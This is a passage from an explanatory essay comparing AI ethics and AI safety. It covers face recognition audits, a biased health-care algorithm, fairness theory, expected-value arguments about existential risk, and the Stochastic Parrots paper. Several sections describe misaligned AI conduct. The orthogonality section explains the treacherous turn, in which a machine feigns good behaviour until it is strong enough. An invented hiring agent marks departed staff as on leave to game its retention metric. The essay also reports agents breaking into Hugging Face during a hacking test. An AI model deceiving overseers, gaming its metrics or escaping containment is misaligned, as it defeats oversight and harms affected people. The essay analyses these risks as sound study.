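NIST, the US government's standards agency, answered the question Amazon had raised. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from visa, immigration and border records. Like Wood, Grother and his colleagues pointed out that people had widely cited the gender-classification studies as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested.

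A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar any two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the program reports a match. A false positive occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false negative when two photographs of the same person score below it. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so if the program is worse at telling apart the faces of one group, false positives will be more common in that group.

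For most of the algorithms, NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of 3. With good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. With American mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men.

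The differences were not inevitable, since some of the most accurate programs for searching large databases had no detectable difference in false positives. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that who appears in the training photographs affects the error rate. Grother and colleagues therefore told buyers to find out about their own algorithm rather than rely on general statements about face recognition.

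The harm from a mistake also depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again. A false match in a search for a suspect could lead to a false accusation or an arrest. In some investigations the police set no threshold and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces, which an officer then looks through. The program's false positive rate hardly matters then, because it always returns 50 faces. Much depends instead on whether the officer can tell them apart, which NIST did not test.

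In June 2020, three of the companies named in the audits changed their policies on police use of face recognition. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police departments until the United States had a national law on it. The immediate cause was the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It would be too much to credit the audits with these decisions, but they had given campaigners specific figures about the companies. The changes were voluntary and did not bind other suppliers.

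### The health-care algorithm

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional attention from nurses. The team included Sendhil Mullainathan, who had worked on the impossibility theorem with Kleinberg. The researchers examined both the program's scores and the target its developer had trained it to predict, and found the fault in that target.

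The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developer had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care, which is generally higher for sicker people. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. If two people have the same badly controlled diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and the other cannot get time off work to go, the second will have lower bills. A program that predicts bills will rank that person as healthier.

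Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and fewer of them got the extra help than their health warranted. The program did not use race as an input. It also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a test like Northpointe's if the auditors had checked its scores against costs alone. They found the bias only because they compared the scores with medical evidence of illness.

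AI safety researchers would call this goal misspecification, the same fault as in the agent that deletes its tests. It also makes the problem with arrest data in COMPAS easier to see. Obermeyer's team could compare costs with medical records, but ProPublica had no independent record of who had committed crimes.

The researchers showed that a program trained to predict a measure of health, or a combination of health and cost, would be much less biased, and the developer worked with them on such a change. Unlike a court using COMPAS, the developer did not have to choose between two incompatible ideas of fairness, because the original program had been trained to predict the wrong thing.

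### Audits as evidence

Testing by demographic group has since become routine in at least one part of the industry. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a public web page, has a table, last updated in March 2025, showing how the false positive and false negative rates of face recognition algorithms vary with age, sex and race. A police force or an airport can consult it before buying, which was impossible when Buolamwini and Gebru began their work. Developers also publish results by group in model cards, short documents that accompany a model. But NIST still reports differences between groups, and it notes that false negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, so a good result in the table doesn't guarantee good results for an agency with badly placed cameras.

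These audits set a demanding standard of evidence for AI ethics by measuring harm in deployed products. Other people could also check the best of them. Because ProPublica released its data, Chouldechova could explain the dispute with Northpointe, and a later researcher could find the mistake in the reoffending rate. Outsiders could not correct Northpointe's formula or Amazon's internal test in this way.

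Obermeyer's team came closest to meeting the standard, because the scores they examined helped decide which patients got extra care. ProPublica counted mistaken ratings of real defendants, but not the extra days in jail that those ratings may have caused. The parliamentarians in *Gender Shades* were not harmed when software misclassified their portraits, so the study was evidence of harm only if we assume that similar software would make similar mistakes about people whom those mistakes could harm.

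## What kinds of reasoning does each side rely on?

The auditors could count mistakes because the programs they tested were already in use. No superintelligent machine exists yet, so people who worry about one have to estimate probabilities and argue about how it would behave. They took much of their reasoning from decision theory, which studies how to choose when the results are uncertain, while AI ethics researchers took much of theirs from law and the social sciences.

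### Bias before machine learning

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the academic study of algorithmic bias to the late 1990s and cites three categories of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 1996. They called a computer system biased only if it discriminated both systematically and unfairly, which excluded random errors and consistent errors that had no unfair result.

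- **Preexisting bias** comes from institutions, practices and attitudes. The health-care program that ranked patients by cost inherited it from unequal spending.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the technology. A screen that lists ten candidates at a time in alphabetical order favours people called Adams.
- **Emergent bias** appears in use, for instance when people whom the designers never had in mind start to depend on the system.

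An engineer who looks only at the code will find the second kind and probably miss the other two. Friedman's remedy was Value Sensitive Design. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes how designers using this method go back and forth between philosophical, empirical and technical work so that they build in the values they intend.

The idea of intersectionality came from employment law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined how American courts had treated Black women who sued their employers. In one case, five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and had later laid off all those it hired after 1970 because they had the least seniority. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although all of them were white. It told the plaintiffs to pursue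 their race claim in another lawsuit and would not let them combine the two claims to obtain what it called a "super-remedy".

In another case a woman named Moore sued Hughes Helicopters over promotions. White men held at least 70% of the first-level supervisory jobs there, and Black women never more than 2.2%. But because Moore had complained of discrimination against Black women, the court would not let her use figures for all women or for all Black employees. The remaining group was so small that two promotions would have brought it up to the expected number, and the court found no proof of discrimination. The choice of whom to count had decided the case before anyone did the statistics. (Other courts did accept such claims, as Crenshaw notes.)

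Buolamwini and Gebru applied this lesson when they broke down error rates by skin type and sex together. But Crenshaw wanted more than finer categories. She argued that adding Black women to a framework built around other people's experience would not be enough, because the framework itself was at fault.

Other scholars studied race and technology directly. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), counts Safiya Noble's work on discrimination in web search among the studies from which AI ethics grew. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin has written about technologies that look neutral but reproduce racial inequality.

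### The abstraction traps

Science and technology studies is the branch of social science that examines how people and machines shape each other. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, used it to criticise the mathematical research on fairness. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest, which they call abstraction. The paper argues that fairness is a property of a whole court or a whole hiring process, so a researcher who draws the box around the program alone has left out what matters. It describes five ways of going wrong:

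- **The framing trap** is failing to model the whole system. A designer may promise that a risk score will keep racial disparities below some limit, but the promise assumes that judges follow the score. If they follow it only sometimes, or override it more often for one group, it may be worthless.
- **The portability trap** is moving a tool to a setting it was not made for. French engineers once designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, because they had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people there paid for electricity.
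- **The formalism trap** is expecting a formula to capture all that fairness means. Firing someone can be legal or illegal depending on the reason, though the result is identical, and a formula that looks only at results cannot tell the two apart.
- **The ripple effect trap** is forgetting that a tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and defendants may lie on the questionnaire once they know its purpose.
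- **The solutionism trap** is assuming that the answer must involve technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could simply release most defendants charged with non-violent crimes.

Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, so that whether to build anything comes first.

Some of the critics had helped to develop the mathematics they criticised. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the critique, had earlier helped to write one of the formulas it targeted. The formula expressed the "80% rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law under which a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. They now pointed out that the 80% figure is only the start of a legal argument. The employer may reply that its selection test is necessary for the job, and the worker may then show that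 the employer refused an equally good test that discriminates less.

The mathematicians also supplied some of the critics' best evidence. Chouldechova and Kleinberg's group proved that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, and Selbst and colleagues infer that people can choose between them only by considering the social setting. In a first screening of job applications, for example, a wrong rejection ends a candidate's chances, while a wrong acceptance wastes an hour of an interviewer's time. In bail decisions, a wrong "high risk" label can keep someone in jail.

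Engineers have a fair complaint about this tradition. A call for justice or inclusion may be right and still give the programmer nothing to do, an objection Roytburg and Miller report as the "scoping argument". The same complaint applies to the traps, because there is always more context to include. Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can model all of it, and recommend including at least one social element, such as the judge's response, alongside the technical one. Much of the work they criticise did not meet even this modest demand.

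### The expected-value argument

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8 billion), not counting future generations. Although most likely nobody dies, on this reasoning a person who wants to save as many lives as possible should take the 1% chance as seriously as the certain loss of 80 million people.

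This does not yet show that anyone should work on AI instead of malaria, because it leaves out how much good the work would do. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. If $1 billion of safety research cut the risk by one hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation at $1,250 each, a quarter of the cost with bed nets. If the risk started at 0.01%, the same proportional cut would save 8,000 lives at $125,000 each, 25 times the cost with bed nets. The costs per life are equal when the initial risk is 0.25%.

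Bostrom reached far larger numbers by including people who do not exist yet. In a 2013 paper, he supposed that a billion people at a time might live on Earth for another billion years, which makes about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in 100 million would then be worth 100 million lives. He proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe.

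Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully, but disputes the calculations. One of his objections is that they leave out background risk. Saving humanity from a plague is worth less if a war is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. He reworked a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. The most favourable of the estimate's three methods had put the cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. When he added a 20% risk of extinction from all causes in every century, that cost rose to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for good global health charities. Under the other two methods, it was thousands of dollars or more.

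People who believe that the future is very dangerous have less reason to expect an enormous payoff from saving it. In one simple model, described in a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, the value of removing risk in this century cannot exceed *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. If the risk is 20%, the limit is the value of five centuries. Longtermists can reply that the danger may be temporary. If humanity gets through a bad period and the risk then falls permanently to almost nothing, the expected payoff is enormous again. That is possible, but longtermists would need a separate argument that the risk will fall this way.

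Some longtermists have turned against maxipok for a different reason. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the far future rival preventing catastrophe in expected value. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also reject the rule in *Against Maxipok*.

### Objections that remain

None of these corrections affects the figure of 80 million, which counts only people alive now. The most obvious objection to it is that the 1% is made up. ProPublica had court records to work from, but there are no records of civilisations that built superintelligent machines, so estimates of the risk rest on opinion. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at 16.6%, and the median guess at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes was 19%.

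Defenders can answer that people who ignore the risk are also relying on an estimate, that it is close to zero. The decision also does not require a precise figure. In the bed-net example, it is enough to know whether the risk is above or below 0.25%. This is a good answer about the size of the risk, but it does not address how much of the risk research would remove. That share is just as much of a guess, and nobody could check it even afterwards, because a world that survived might have survived without the research.

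Some critics object to basing decisions on tiny chances of huge stakes. If only expected value counts, a promise of enough future lives can outweigh any ordinary good deed, however unlikely the promise is to come true. Philosophers call accepting this conclusion "fanaticism". The objection is serious for Bostrom's one in 100 million, but much less so for 1%, a level of risk that people insure their houses against. It also applies to the individual donor or researcher, whose own chance of making the difference is minute even if the overall risk is large. But individual voters and soldiers are also very unlikely to change the outcome, and few people conclude that elections and wars are unimportant.

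Another objection is about who decides which harms count. Silva and Oduro, following the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, argue that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white and prosperous "Man", as representing all of humanity. They say AI safety therefore treats some harms as catastrophes but classes the harm done to Black people as "bias". They point to the safety policies of leading AI developers. These generally set thresholds at which the company must act, covering loss of control and help with weapons or cyberattacks, but most have no threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

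The arithmetic can include such harms. Every death counts equally in the 80 million, and anyone could add the damage from biased courts and hospitals to the other side of the comparison. But a total cannot show who owes what to whom. Someone who believes that a society must first repair the wrongs it has done will not change their mind just because a different project saves more lives. Thorstad lists reparative duties among the possible objections to longtermism, but he checks the sums partly because he thinks many such objections are hard to sustain if the rival project really is thousands of times more effective.

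### The argument from misspecified goals

A probability of 1% needs justification, and in AI safety the main justification is the argument about goals that underlies the paperclip story. Häggström traces this two-part argument to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014.

The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied that this confuses facts with values, because the machine might know that humans call the killing wrong and still not care.

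The second part, instrumental convergence, is the idea that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. These include survival, acquiring resources, self-improvement and keeping the final goal unchanged. Bostrom added that a machine whose goals conflict with its makers' does best to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. He called this switch the "treacherous turn".

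A safe machine and a dangerous one that is waiting to act would pass the same tests, so good behaviour is weak evidence against a treacherous turn, and it is hard to say what observation would disprove the theory. The argument also assumes that the machine will pursue a goal consistently enough to plan around it, which depends on how engineers build such systems and does not follow from intelligence alone.

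People in AI safety differ over how far to rely on arguments about superintelligence. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. Bostrom is less certain, arguing that the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad, so work on alignment has to come first. *Concrete Problems* focuses on faults that engineers can reproduce in a present-day system and try to fix, so a sceptic about superintelligence can accept all its results.

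### One hiring agent, four specialists

An invented case shows how these habits of thought differ in practice. A warehouse company uses an AI agent to read job applications and choose whom to interview. It also lets the agent update staff records. The target is the share of recruits who are still employed after a year. The agent learns from old files in which few Black women had stayed that long, so it rarely invites them. It also discovers that it can mark people who have quit as "on unpaid leave", in which case they still count as employed. The retention figure looks excellent. Here are its invitations:

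| | Applicants | Invited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| White women | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Black men | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Black women | 100 | 5 | 5% |

A mathematical fairness researcher would compare invitation rates. The agent invites 21% of women and 23% of men, and 20% of Black applicants and 22.5% of white applicants, so it passes the 80% rule on both sex and race. The problem appears only when sex and race are considered together, much as the General Motors plaintiffs had said. The researcher would probably recommend retraining the agent with a limit on the gaps between all four combined groups.

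A critical scholar would ask why Black women had been leaving. Interviews with former employees might show that supervisors gave them the worst shifts, in which case the agent has learned to reduce turnover that the company itself caused. The scholar would also find out whether managers follow the agent's list and whether rejected applicants can challenge it. The scholar might recommend dealing with the supervisors and dropping the agent.

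A safety engineer would probably notice the false records first. The engineer would read the agent's logs, then put copies of the agent in a test environment with similar loopholes to see how often it uses them and whether it hides this. To fix the problem, the engineer would stop the agent from editing the records used to measure its success and have people check a sample of them against the payroll.

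A theorist of superintelligence would care less about this warehouse than about what a much more capable agent would do with the same incentive. Such an agent might foresee the payroll check and falsify the payroll records too. Good results in the engineer's tests would therefore do little to reassure the theorist, who might recommend slowing the development of more capable agents until somebody knows how to give them the right goals. The theorist relies mostly on argument, using the false records as a small illustration.

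The company needs more than one of these people. The fairness researcher's limit would leave the false records in place, and the engineer's payroll check would do nothing for Black women. After both repairs, the engineer would have an agent that does what the company intended, but the critical scholar would still object to choosing workers by how long they will put up with the job when the company could find out why people leave.

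## Does the division into near-term and long-term risks hold up?

In the warehouse example, the safety engineer and the fairness researcher were both dealing with an agent already at work. Only the theorist was worried about machines that nobody had built yet. Even so, from 2015 onwards people often called the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" or "short-term" and those of AI safety "long-term".

### Where the labels came from

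The open letter of January 2015 came with a list of research worth doing, divided into "short-term" and "long-term". Its early signatories numbered over 70 and included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The total later passed 8,000.

The published version of the list, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), includes unemployment, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy among its short-term topics. It does not include biased decisions by programs, though it mentions that inequality caused by automation might fall unevenly by race, class and gender. So "short-term" did not yet refer to the work of AI ethics researchers.

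Russell and colleagues listed the same four kinds of engineering problem under both short-term and long-term research: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security and control. In their short-term example of a validity problem, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. In the long-term example, a much more capable system takes control of its own reward signal. This is much the same fault at two levels of ability. They gave no date for the second, but they didn't think the long-term research could wait. They compared it to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire, and recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard came up with the chain reaction.

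People in AI ethics used the label "near-term" for their own work. The full title of Crawford and Whittaker's New York symposium ended with the words "in the Near Term", as recorded in *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016), a speech that President Obama's chief economist gave there.

Crawford's New York Times essay that year, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, called the "hand-wringing" over superintelligence a distraction from the "very real problems" of AI today, such as discrimination at work and in the courts. She observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a machine predator might be the biggest threat. But "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". On this view, whether a threat lies in the future depends partly on who you are. That is a good reason to take the harms she listed seriously, but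 it is not evidence about the threat from superintelligence, because affluent white men might still be right about it.

In 2018, Baum turned the labels into names for two factions. His "presentists" claimed that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, by which he meant AI that people had built or could build "within a small number of years". His "futurists" claimed that it should go to AI that could radically transform the world. Many futurists cared less about dates than their name suggests, because they thought such AI deserved attention even if it was unlikely and centuries away. Baum also found it ironic that the futurists' principle that all lives count equally, which is a reason to oppose racial bias, could become a reason to ignore it. If the principle covers future lives too, and there could be far more of those, it becomes a reason to work instead on whatever might decide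 humanity's future.

Baum wanted to replace both factions with a different pair: "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. This would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side, but Baum acknowledged that it would not settle what they should work on first.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the apparent disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. They argued that policies and research directions chosen now could affect outcomes much later, so people with long-term concerns had reason to care about current issues. People with short-term concerns could use the others' forecasts. But their definitions mixed timing with certainty, since they described short-term issues as immediate or imminent and longer-term issues as both further off and "less certain".

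### Four questions instead of one

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found this kind of mixture throughout the literature. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined an issue as near-term if society was "grappling with" it today, and as long-term if it arose only or mainly once AI was much more advanced. Cyberattacks could be both, since they are a problem now and stronger AI could make them much worse. A slow decline in privacy that today's technology causes but people notice only in twenty years would be neither.

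Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions that the two labels had run together:

- **Capabilities:** Does the issue concern current AI or much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** Do the effects on society come immediately or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** Do people understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** How large could the harm be?

All four are matters of degree. The first two are about time, and the other two help explain what people choose to work on. The best-understood harms are seldom the largest imaginable ones, so researchers who want solid evidence will tend to choose different subjects from those who want to prevent the worst outcome. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension might be a central cause of the divide.

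Here is roughly how three issues come out:

| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending | Current systems | Immediate refusals, then a lasting loss of wealth | High, since auditors can compare refusals | Serious for many people, but no threat to humanity |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Current systems, and stronger ones later | Mostly immediate | High that attacks happen, low on how bad they could get | From one stolen password to a failed power grid |
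| Loss of control | Current agents in minor cases, far more advanced AI for a takeover | Immediate in minor cases, permanent after a takeover | High for minor cases, low for a takeover | From a deleted file to human extinction |

Only the extreme version of the third issue is "long-term" in most of the senses that people gave the word. The first issue isn't simply near-term either, because a program in use today can do much of its harm decades later. If a bank's program refuses a mortgage to a Black family that could have repaid it, the family may go on renting, and thirty years later the children may have no house to inherit.

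Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected this combination, the lasting effects of current or slightly better AI. They charted capabilities against impacts and placed the AI Now Institute in the corner for current systems with immediate effects. Their own work was mostly on longer-lasting effects of less advanced AI, so they had an interest in calling the area neglected. But the labels "near-term" and "long-term" do make it easy to overlook. Researchers looking for near-term problems would study the refused mortgage and those looking for long-term problems would study superintelligence, so neither group would study the inheritance.

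The labels also led people to misread each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. In his remark about overpopulation on Mars, Ng was also asking how anyone could work productively on a problem so remote, and a predicted arrival date alone does not answer that question.

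### When "long-term" means a few years

Häggström made a simpler objection to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" in 2024, which was that forecasts had changed. Until 2020 or 2021, estimates of when AI would become powerful enough to decide humanity's future tended to be decades away. The most ambitious analysis of that period, by Ajeya Cotra, gave a median of about three decades from 2020, with a very wide spread. By 2024 many estimates were in single digits of years, and he noticed that they seemed to be shorter nearer San Francisco. He proposed dropping both labels because calling something "long-term" is confusing when many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

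His argument depends on those forecasts, which could be wrong. The pattern around San Francisco may exist because people there know more about the newest systems, or because they repeat each other's opinions. Someone who still expects the event in 2060 can call it long-term without confusion, but the two sides disagree about the date. "Long-term" is a poor name for the subject of their dispute because it includes one side's answer. Prunkl and Whittlestone's objections would hold even if everyone agreed on 2060.

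Baum had pointed out that long-term AI might one day become near-term AI, and expected people who cared about AI's effects on society to take an interest in it then. As forecasts became shorter, anyone who had dismissed concerns about long-term AI only because it was far off should have become more worried. But in 2024 Häggström still found prominent AI ethicists dismissing existential risk altogether, and complained that they rarely explained why. They may not have believed the new forecasts, or distance may never have been their main objection.

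The agent break-outs of 2026 make the near-term and long-term labels harder to defend. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in August. A break-out of this kind belongs under both headings in the research priorities of 2015, where cyberattack is a short-term topic, while building a "container" for an AI system and defending against attacks "from within" it are long-term ones.

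The break-in at one company is near-term by three of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions, because it involves existing systems, has immediate effects and leaves records that investigators can examine. On the fourth, extremity, it is very far from human extinction. Yet it raises a worry that people used to call long-term, that an AI system will act outside the limits its operators set.

This does not mean that a takeover is near. A critic can blame a break-out on weak security. An agent that escaped a test would also have to stop people from ever shutting it down for the loss of control to be permanent. People in AI safety can reply that escape is one step in the scenario they have been describing, and that this step is no longer theoretical. Both points are reasonable, because a break-out is strong evidence that containment can fail and much weaker evidence about the later steps. It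 therefore makes sense to estimate the likelihood of each step separately instead of arguing over whether "loss of control" is a present risk.

### What still separates the concerns

The two sets of concerns are still distinct because the evidence for them differs. An auditor can count the loan applications a bank refuses, but the probability of an AI takeover is still an estimate. Forecasts that put it sooner make the argument more urgent, but they are also estimates.

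The risks also differ in whom they harm. Biased lending hurts particular people, many of them already worse off, and a court can order the bank to compensate them. An AI takeover that killed everyone would harm rich and poor alike and leave no court to order compensation. Prunkl and Whittlestone observed that someone who believes society should help its worst-off members first is likely to work on fairness, however they weigh harms that are certain against harms that are extreme. Someone else might put saving the most lives first, and the two could choose different work even if they agreed on when each harm might occur and how likely it was.

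The concerns also call for different timing. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* argues that research on existing systems tends to be reactive. Widespread concern about algorithmic bias, for example, followed well-publicised mistakes such as those in parole ratings. A bank can correct its program after a scandal, though the families it refused may never recover what they lost, but after an AI takeover there might be no chance to correct anything. People preparing for human-level AI have the opposite difficulty, because the concern is too abstract to give much guidance about what to do now. The page calls this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them.

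The Cambridge page recommends studying the next 5 to 15 years, when the effects may be close enough to predict but not too entrenched to prevent. This is sensible if human-level AI is more than 15 years away. If the short forecasts are right, the "mid-term" period includes human-level AI, which was supposed to be long-term, and a third label based on time has the same fault as the first two.

### From dates to "ethics" and "safety"

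Häggström used "AI ethics" and "AI safety" in place of the old terms, as many people now do. These names refer to communities, so they do not become false when a forecast changes. They are also slightly fairer than the old pair, since "near-term" can suggest short-sightedness and "long-term" can suggest wisdom. But they are not much use for sorting risks. AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, matters both to someone who wants to protect patients' medical records and to someone who fears that an AI system will copy itself onto other computers.

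Another contrast, between "present" or "real" harms and "speculative" ones, replaces time with certainty. Crawford was already writing of "very real problems" in 2016. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a statement by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of algorithms, uses both sets of terms. AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously, but that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence receive too much attention while highly capable models already need governing. It describes its work as focused on "real, current, and immediate challenges", along with AI's benefits, but does not use "real" to mean that the other risks are imaginary.

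"Speculative" can mislead in the same way. It describes how much people know about a risk, and a poorly understood risk may still be large. The word also does not separate the two fields cleanly. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether data-hungry AI might permanently change what people expect to keep private. Any answer is speculative, but AI ethics researchers have good reason to study the question.

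## What did the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argue, and what happened to its authors at Google?

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, mattered to both fields. It helped persuade Aaronson that people could do real experiments on AI safety. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, saw it as another in a series of ever-larger language models that companies were building without enough thought about the harm.

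Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had started it in 2017. The team had about a dozen members, including social scientists, and Gebru and Mitchell had helped to devise model cards. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they wrote a paper together, with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students. They did not expect it to cause a sensation. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the paper contained no new experiments and that an academic who read it early on found it "middle of the road".

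### Cost

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big. Google's BERT, which they dated to 2019, had 340 million parameters, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion in 2021.

Training such models takes a lot of electricity. The paper relied on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which examined a translation model whose developers had used a program to search through many possible designs. Strubell's team estimated that the search emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also estimated that gaining a tenth of a point on a standard translation score in this way cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and Gebru were especially concerned about who would suffer the environmental harm. They asked whether it was fair to impose the effects of English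 language models on people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, when nobody was building similar models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The figure of 284 tonnes was far too high. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the true figure at about 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had worked from published information and assumed that Google ran the search on full-sized models and ordinary hardware, but Google had used small models and efficient chips. Google had an interest in a low figure, though it was also working from its own records. Patterson's team estimated that training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tonnes, so training a very large model could still emit more than 284 tonnes.

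Total electricity use has kept growing despite gains in efficiency. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, not only those for AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected that to more than double by 2030. Although the paper's best-known number was wrong, its authors were right to worry about the trend. They also warned that running a popular model could eventually use more energy than training it, which is easier to believe now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

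### Data that nobody can check

Developers collected most of the training text from the web, in quantities too large for anyone to read. Bender and Gebru used the term "documentation debt" for the problem that nobody recorded what was in the data at the start, and it then became too large to document afterwards. Researchers who examined GPT-2's training text found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

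An audit of the finished model cannot fully make up for this. Auditors have to decide in advance which groups to test for, and most start from the categories in American discrimination law, which may not suit other countries. They also rely on software that scores text for abuse, and one program gave sentences higher "toxicity" scores because they mentioned a marginalised group. Bender and colleagues therefore recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

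The industry did not take this advice. In its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI did not even explain how it had put the training data together. But the advice was demanding, because a developer who followed it alone would have ended up with a much smaller model than its competitors.

### Whose views the data contain

"Stochastic Parrots" argued that even a dataset as big as the web leaves people out, and traced how this happens at each stage of collecting and filtering the data. Poorer and older people are less likely to be online. GPT-2's developers took pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. OpenAI then filtered the web pages for GPT-3 by how closely they resembled GPT-2's data. The developers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them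 sexual. This excludes pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people write about their own lives.

Bender and Gebru expected white supremacist and misogynistic views to be overrepresented as a result. They also feared "value-lock", in which models keep repeating old attitudes after a social movement has changed how people talk.

Since then, developers have added a stage of training in which people rate the model's answers. This has made open abuse much less common, but it has not made the models representative. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with American opinion polls and found that models with this extra training leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. This bias differs from the one Bender and Gebru predicted, but it supports their more general claim that a huge dataset does not guarantee a fair sample of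 opinion.

### Fluent text without meaning

The paper's title comes from its most disputed argument. Bender and Gebru called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, on their account, it strings words together according to how probable the combinations are, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means governed by probability.)

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had set out the reasoning in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a very clever octopus taps into it. The octopus has never seen the islands, but after listening for long enough it can imitate one of the people and keep up small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has learned only from the messages and doesn't know what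 a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller argued that a language model likewise learns from the form of language without access to what the words refer to.

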